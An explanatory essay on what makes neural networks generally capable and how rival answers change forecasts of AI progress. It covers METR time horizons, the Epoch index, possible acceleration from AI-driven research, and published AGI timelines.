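While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." He wants a network to learn a world model from sights and sounds as well as words. His design, called JEPA, predicts a compressed description of what will happen next and ignores details such as exact pixel values. A second system would act in the world and learn from the results, using the world model to try out actions in advance.

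In one test, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move particular objects it had never seen before. This is real generalisation, but planning with such models still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. World models that generate video are also at an early stage. The head of one company that builds them told the publication Transformer that they were roughly equivalent to GPT-2.

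At least part of the fault in the taxi map came from the data, since the networks trained on random walks also learned by predicting the next step. The map is therefore weaker support for LeCun's complaint about language models than it seems. The Othello networks and Claude's shared workspace show that predicting the next token can produce a partial model of the world.

David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026, thinks general capability requires learning from experience. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build systems that learn entirely from their own actions, without imitating human data. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which beat a leading chess program without studying any human games. But nobody has yet produced broad capability from reward alone. Each AlphaZero network played only one game, and the Adaptive Agent was general only within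 its simulated world. Sun and colleagues' language model gained new abilities from reinforcement learning, but only after pretraining and with help reaching its first successes.

In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an "age of scaling" that has now been followed by another age of research, with much bigger computers. He also said that current models generalise far worse than people. The bouncing-ball model's failure on problems that needed a different kind of solution offers some support for that claim. But evidence that models generalise poorly does not show how to fix the problem, and a supporter of scaling could reply that the training tasks were too few and too similar.

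Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, doubts that language models can invent truly new ideas. He compares them to a net that can get denser with more data and weights but will always have holes. He argues that people keep adding to a network of concepts and changing the links between them, whereas a language model's weights are fixed once training ends. His company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with symbolic AI, which works with explicit concepts and rules.

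The company says its system designed a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, using a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's journalists gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though they admit they are not experts. Scientists had been publishing designs like this for decades, so neither system had to invent a concept. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against Cao's view, because the model worked out unfamiliar rules with its weights fixed. But Cao has in mind the invention of concepts such as entropy, which is much harder than discovering the rules of a small grid game.

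Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is a roughly 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing. Even if none are, he expects existing techniques to need "some innovation" as they scale up, so his estimate implies a less than 50 per cent chance that scale alone is enough.

### Is general intelligence a separate mechanism?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thinks that a language model has an enormous collection of ready-made methods but cannot make new ones. For example, a model can solve an equation whose variable has a meaningless name it has never seen, like "vulpnftj", because it has a method with a slot for any name. Other methods have slots for a kind of equation, or for a whole branch of mathematics. A model with enough of these methods could handle almost anything people ask without being generally intelligent in Ruthenis's sense.

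A general intelligence could form a new concept and immediately use it to make plans. If you had forgotten noughts and crosses and someone told you the rules, you would probably see that the centre square is valuable before imagining a single game. Ruthenis believes that one planning algorithm makes this possible, and that a mind either has it or does not, just as a computer either can run any program or cannot. The algorithm would be useful only to a system that already had a complicated model of the world, because narrow rules solve simple problems more efficiently. Small networks would therefore not benefit from learning it.

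The thresholds in the task diversity experiments are a small-scale version of this. But each procedure had its own threshold, and no experiment has found a single point at which many unrelated abilities appear together.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores do not look like a single switch either, because they rose in several steps. Ruthenis could reply that a new mechanism might have little influence when it first forms and gain more with further training, so scores would rise gradually even if the mechanism appeared suddenly. Ruthenis acknowledges that this makes the theory hard to test from a model's behaviour.

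Critics on the forum point out that computers have for decades been able to run any program, and that combining them with general planning algorithms has achieved much less than other improvements. They also doubt that people have an algorithm that other animals lack. Language and culture let people accumulate concepts over generations, which could explain the difference.

Ruthenis makes a more testable claim in the discussion of *A Bear Case*, a 2025 post predicting that no known method will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). If reasoning models had learned one compact procedure for reasoning, they should be able to apply it for as long as a problem requires. Instead, their range seems limited, and developers can extend it only with a lot more training. The 2026 tests of tracking changing variables fit this description, since leading commercial models failed on long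 inputs even though the task only required repeating one simple operation.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim is evidence on the other side, because the work involved keeping thousands of agents on track. However, computers can often check mathematical work, so developers can train models on it intensively. A stricter test would be to remove everything about a deep subject, such as general relativity, from a model's training data and see whether the model could work out the theory. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Ruthenis was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, but still put the chance that they would transform the world at about 20 per cent.

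### How little text a child needs

People become generally capable with much less text than a language model needs. BabyLM, a competition to train models on a child-sized collection of text, uses about 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by the early teens. Developers of leading commercial models rarely publish comparable figures, but a commenter on *A Bear Case* says that Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, took about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and used 40 tokens per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the model must have had about 400 billion weights and been trained on about 16 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 120,000 times as much text as BabyLM uses.

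Driving seems to show a similar gap, though its size is hard to measure. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. But the teenager has already spent years watching traffic and moving around, and Waymo's total includes any miles beyond the minimum its cars needed.

The gap also depends on which stage of learning we compare. With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on almost every ARC-AGI-3 level, so a pretrained network can learn at least some new tasks as quickly as a person. Most of the inefficiency seems to be in pretraining. Researchers have proposed several explanations for how children avoid such a long first stage.

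Children learn from sight, hearing and touch as well as from language, and the raw signals from a whole childhood might amount to as much data as a language model's training text. Gwern replies in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that most of these signals are repetitive and predictable. Finzi and colleagues found that images contain much less learnable structure than text, which supports his argument. Gwern also points out that blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. This rules out any explanation that depends on sight alone or hearing alone, but these people still learn a great deal from their other senses.

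**Active learning.** Children can ask questions and choose what to explore, and in theory a learner that chooses its examples well needs far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that children choose well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and he spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the sound. These are only anecdotes, and they don't show whether children choose better when they ask an adult a question.

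Having a body might give a child common sense that text can't provide. According to Gwern, training networks on robot data hasn't improved them on other tasks, while robots have benefited a lot from networks trained on text. This is evidence against the idea that common sense requires a body, but robot data are scarce and cover few situations compared with a child's life.

**Evolved priors.** Evolution may have given people an inductive bias that suits the world they live in. Babies only minutes old prefer shapes arranged like a face. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, suggests in *Transformer* that people may be better only at learning what matters in human life, not at learning in general.

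In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals depend heavily on innate abilities, but that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits at two bits per letter. Gwern loosely estimates that the brain has 100 trillion adjustable connections. Even at one bit per connection, a full list would need about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Evolution must therefore pass on compact rules for growing and adjusting a brain. Finzi and colleagues estimate that a trillion tokens of text contain 90 billion bits of learnable structure. This figure and the genome's size measure different things, but they suggest that a child does not inherit anything like the knowledge in a pretrained model. If evolution explains the gap, it probably does so by providing a better way of learning.

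Gwern is also sceptical of inherited priors. Some animals can walk within hours of birth, while a human baby needs more than 5,000 hours before it can crawl. This is stronger evidence against humans inheriting ready-made skills than against their inheriting a better way of learning.

### A scaled-up primate brain

In 2012 the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argued that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. If she is right, evolution may have produced human intelligence without a special design. Among primates, brain weight grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, whereas in rodents it grows much faster, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and weighs close to what the primate pattern predicts.

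This modestly supports the scaling hypothesis, since it suggests that human intelligence did not require an exceptional number of neurons for a primate brain of that size. But neuron counts don't measure how neurons connect or how those connections change with learning, and a small genetic difference could alter either. People also have language and culture, so comparing them with other apes does not isolate the effect of brain size. Gwern himself mentions that ravens and parrots are remarkably intelligent for their small brains.

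AI developers have increased both network size and training data, but the human case supports only the increase in size. People have much larger brains than chimpanzees, but they don't learn from trillions of words. If brain size explains why people are more capable, a larger brain must let them learn more from limited experience.

### Catapulting

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern suggests that memorising too much prevents a network from finding general rules. Ordinary training takes a network to the nearest set of weights with a low loss, which is usually a mixture of stored answers and shortcuts. The human brain may avoid this by being enormous for the amount of data it receives and by changing its connections drastically as it learns.

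To imitate this, engineers would train a network of perhaps 100 trillion weights on a collection about the size of BabyLM's, filtered to be as varied as possible and to contain little worth memorising. The step size, η in the formula for gradient descent, would repeatedly rise and fall. Large steps would "catapult" the network out of a memorising solution, and small steps would then refine whatever it found. Gwern expects the many weights to provide smooth routes between distant solutions. The network would forget most of its training text and do badly on tests of knowledge, but it would eventually find general rules.

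Gwern thinks this proposal could explain why people forget most of their early childhood, and why some people with extraordinary memories have trouble with abstract ideas. He still rates it "unlikely".

He suggests testing it first on arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems and try many training schedules on small language models. They would look for a schedule that makes the error on those problems fall faster as training is scaled up, even if the model does worse on average. They could then examine the weights to see whether the model had learned a real method of addition. They could also train a small image network this way and check whether it resists adversarial examples. Few theories predict that an unusual schedule could achieve this, so success would be informative.

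Small experiments on grokking give reasons for doubt. Extra data helped Kataria's networks far more than extra width, and Varma and colleagues' networks went back to memorising when they had too little data. In Song and Ye's experiments, larger networks were more likely to memorise than learn the rule. None of these experiments used Gwern's schedule, which is meant to prevent memorising. He also cites work from 2025 on training with limited text, which favours larger networks, strong regularisation and many passes through the data. That work supports part of his recipe but not the leap between distant solutions.

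A failed test would be hard to interpret, because Gwern expects a catapulted network to look like a failure for most of its training. His focus on the rate of improvement helps, because the network should visibly improve faster on hard problems before it overtakes an ordinary one.

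## How does the answer change forecasts of AI progress?

Each account of what makes a network general implies a different way to forecast. If scale on broad data is enough, forecasters can extend recent trends. If capability spreads only to work with plenty of data or checkable answers, progress will be faster in those jobs than in others. If general capability requires a new idea, the date it arrives depends on when someone finds that idea. Under all three accounts, a trend based on one run at each scale may mislead, because networks that differ only in their random seeds can gain different abilities.

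### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human, not the model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

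P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The exponent α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, so a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would mean an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours.

In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and it had few left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person 8 hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those (METR, 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) illustrates the uncertainty with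 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with a plausible range of 5 to 66.

### Extending the trend

Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon has to double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10) to reach 160 hours, about a working month. If it doubles every 4 months, that takes about 13 months, until June 2027. If it doubles every 7 months, it takes about 23 months, until April 2028.

The growth rate depends on which years the forecaster includes. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. If the horizon kept doubling every 89 days, it would reach 160 hours in under 10 months.

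*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes results that METR published in November 2026 from a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a news report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Two more doublings would take the horizon from 40 hours to 160 in mid-2027, close to the 13-month projection. In one of the three possible futures in *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time returned to 7 months by the end of 2026, but the new figures show no sign of that slowdown.

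The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10 per cent. However, a consistent error in those human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models covered most of the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and late 2024, so a trend fitted to those years may be too steep.

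Even if scale is enough, the forecast dates hold only while developers keep adding computing power, data and better methods at the same pace. A trend over time doesn't show how much each of these contributes. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) attributes much of that year's progress to reinforcement learning and says it largely didn't need larger training runs.

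### The Epoch index and a possible acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index has also risen steadily. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI puts the growth at 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI puts it at 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Astra, which OpenAI released 13 months later, scored 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That is a rise of about 15 points a year.

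Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent rates.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same graph on different scales, because both use a logistic curve to turn test results into a measure of ability. Both also show progress speeding up in 2024, perhaps only because newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones. The essay also warns against treating either scale as a measure of the amount of capability. By one METR estimate, the horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes,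 that update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

A straight extrapolation could also underestimate progress if AI is speeding up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

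Outsiders can't check this properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

Assuming even slight acceleration can change a long-range forecast greatly. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes 4 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the last. The first 3.3 doublings take about 12 months instead of 13, which is hardly noticeable. But the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon in just over three years. Growth would have to slow before then, and the early data can't show at what point.

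### If progress depends on checkable answers

A long horizon on software tasks need not mean that a model is general. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that they don't involve working with others, and that few limit resources or punish mistakes. METR also compares models to a newcomer, not to an employee who knows the project. Even among METR's tasks, length doesn't determine whether a model succeeds. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, and always failed at another third.

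METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

A field where the horizon is 100 times shorter than in software is 6.6 doublings behind. At the same rate of improvement as software, it will reach software's current horizon in 27 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, or 47 months if it doubles every 7. If the field improves more slowly than software, the gap will grow. For example, if the horizon doubles every 4 months in software but every 12 months in the other field, a 100-fold gap will become 400-fold after a year.

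METR's November update tested work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. But they are improving at designing evaluations. METR rated such work "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and it now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

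Progress inside OpenAI is also uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of 4 to 8 hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. But they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. iXBT notes that staff may have assigned different kinds of task as the agents improved, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

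Naam estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates from the Epoch index and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Its own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's code. If this accounts for a factor of ten, real tasks are still three or four times harder for the models than the benchmark trend suggests.

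Benchmark scores can hide this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These results fit the view that training extends capability mainly to tasks whose answers can be checked. They don't rule out the scaling view, because performance on the harder tasks is improving too and may be only a few years behind.

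### If an idea is missing

If general capability needs a new idea, extending a benchmark trend won't predict when it will arrive. The simplest model treats discovery as a random event with a constant rate r per year. The chance of a discovery within T years is then

1 − e^(−rT)

If researchers find one such idea per decade on average, their chance of finding it within four years is 33 per cent. If progress needs two ideas and researchers can only look for the second after finding the first, the chance of finding both in that time falls to 6 per cent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether "one or two" ideas are missing, which Hassabis is unsure about.

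AI could also help find the missing ideas. If it doubled the rate of discovery, the two chances would rise to 55 and 19 per cent. But METR measured how fast benchmark scores rise, not how often researchers have important ideas. iXBT reports that OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although some pretraining staff said they had developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent.

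### When one run looks like a trend

Developers train few models at the largest scale, so forecasters can't average over many seeds. Suppose that the true horizon doubles every 4 months, and that luck in training and noise in measurement typically shift each model's result by one doubling in either direction. Two models released 6 months apart should differ by 1.5 doublings, but the typical error in that difference is about 1.4 (√2) doublings. A forecaster who compared only these two models could easily infer a doubling time of 2 months, or of nearly 6 years.

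An error of this size is realistic, since the range for Opus 4.6 covers 3.7 doublings. Errors in the tasks affect all models similarly and partly cancel out, but luck in training doesn't. A long series of models is therefore much better evidence than one surprisingly good or bad release.

### Combining the answers

A forecaster who is unsure which answer is right can average the forecasts that follow from each, weighted by how likely each answer seems. Patel (2023) did something like this in *Will scaling work?*, giving a 70 per cent chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that the sceptics were right about language models.

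The table uses invented numbers for a narrower question, which is whether AI will learn unfamiliar jobs as people do by 2030.

| Answer | Chance by 2030 if true (per cent) | Weight, forecaster A (per cent) | Weight, forecaster B (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale on broad data is enough | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Capability follows data and checkable rewards | 35 | 30 | 30 |
| A new idea is needed | 10 | 20 | 50 |

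A's forecast is 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 47.5 per cent. B's is 0.2 × 70 + 0.3 × 35 + 0.5 × 10 = 29.5 per cent. They agree about what each answer implies, so another argument about the slope of METR's graph wouldn't bring their forecasts closer unless it changed their weights. Chance has no row of its own because it adds uncertainty under every answer.

Evidence changes the forecast by changing the weight A gives each answer. Suppose A thinks a large gap between coding and judgment in late 2026 had a 30 per cent chance of appearing if the first answer is right, 80 per cent if the second is right and 70 per cent if the third is right. After seeing the gap, A multiplies each weight by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to 100. The new weights are about 28, 45 and 26 per cent, and the forecast drops from 47.5 to 38 per cent.

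### Published forecasts

The forecasts below concern different milestones. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI soon taking over AI research. The group still publishes forecasts, and the blogger Zvi responds to its latest update in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, told readers in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress driven by AI itself, now seemed likely in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones. Metaculus is a public forecasting site. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records.

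| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50 per cent in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI | 2047 |
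| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 |

The institute's definition of AGI is very demanding, because it requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

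Under this definition, the date of AGI depends on the occupation that AI takes longest to master. An expert who expects uneven progress could therefore agree with Kokotajlo about AI research in 2027 and still expect AGI decades later. Metaculus users likewise forecast a four-year gap between two milestones that both have "general" in their names.

The AI Futures Project's forecast relies most on extending trends and adds acceleration from automated research. It doesn't strictly require that scale is enough, since automated researchers might find a missing idea themselves. The Metaculus and institute figures combine many people's views, so they are mixtures like those of A and B, but with unknown weights. Both surveys predate METR's November reports.

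In October 2025, Bengio and his co-authors on the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, considered further gains more likely than a plateau. But they found the most striking gains on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and warned that these gains don't always carry over to real applications.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Predictions of slow progress on hard problems whose answers can be checked have done badly. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems instead of the original 50. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates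 progress.

People close to the field have made the same mistake. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher found that software predictions made on 14 January for 2026 were much too conservative a month later. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

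Predictions of rapid gains have a mixed record. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), forum users compared the *AI 2027* scenario with results from August 2025. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, by the end of that month, but the best score was about 75. GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person 25 minutes with 80 per cent reliability, while the scenario's curve reached 4 hours at that reliability by the end of 2025. One user took this gap as strong evidence against the curve. But according to Naam, Mythos Preview reached 4 hours in early 2026, only months late.

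By November 2026, Zvi thought the speed-up of research was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, but Naam calculated that the scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by a factor of more than 100.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (May 2025), Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, objected to the more specific prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy cognitive tasks longer than an hour. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the company's 2-to-4-hour research tasks. That is only one company's work, but it suggests the prediction was at least premature.

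This record can refute claims that models would stay unable to do a particular task. It is weaker evidence about which explanation of general capability is right. Mathematics has checkable answers, so both the scaling view and the checkable-rewards view can explain the FrontierMath result. The examples are also not a random sample, because people tend to remember forecasts that were dramatically wrong, and they are not independent, because a few models settled most of them. Forecasts for 2047 or 2050 remain untested.

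Results on work without checkable answers would distinguish the views better. If models improved at such work as fast as they do at mathematics, without special training for it, the checkable-rewards view would be hard to defend. But Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.
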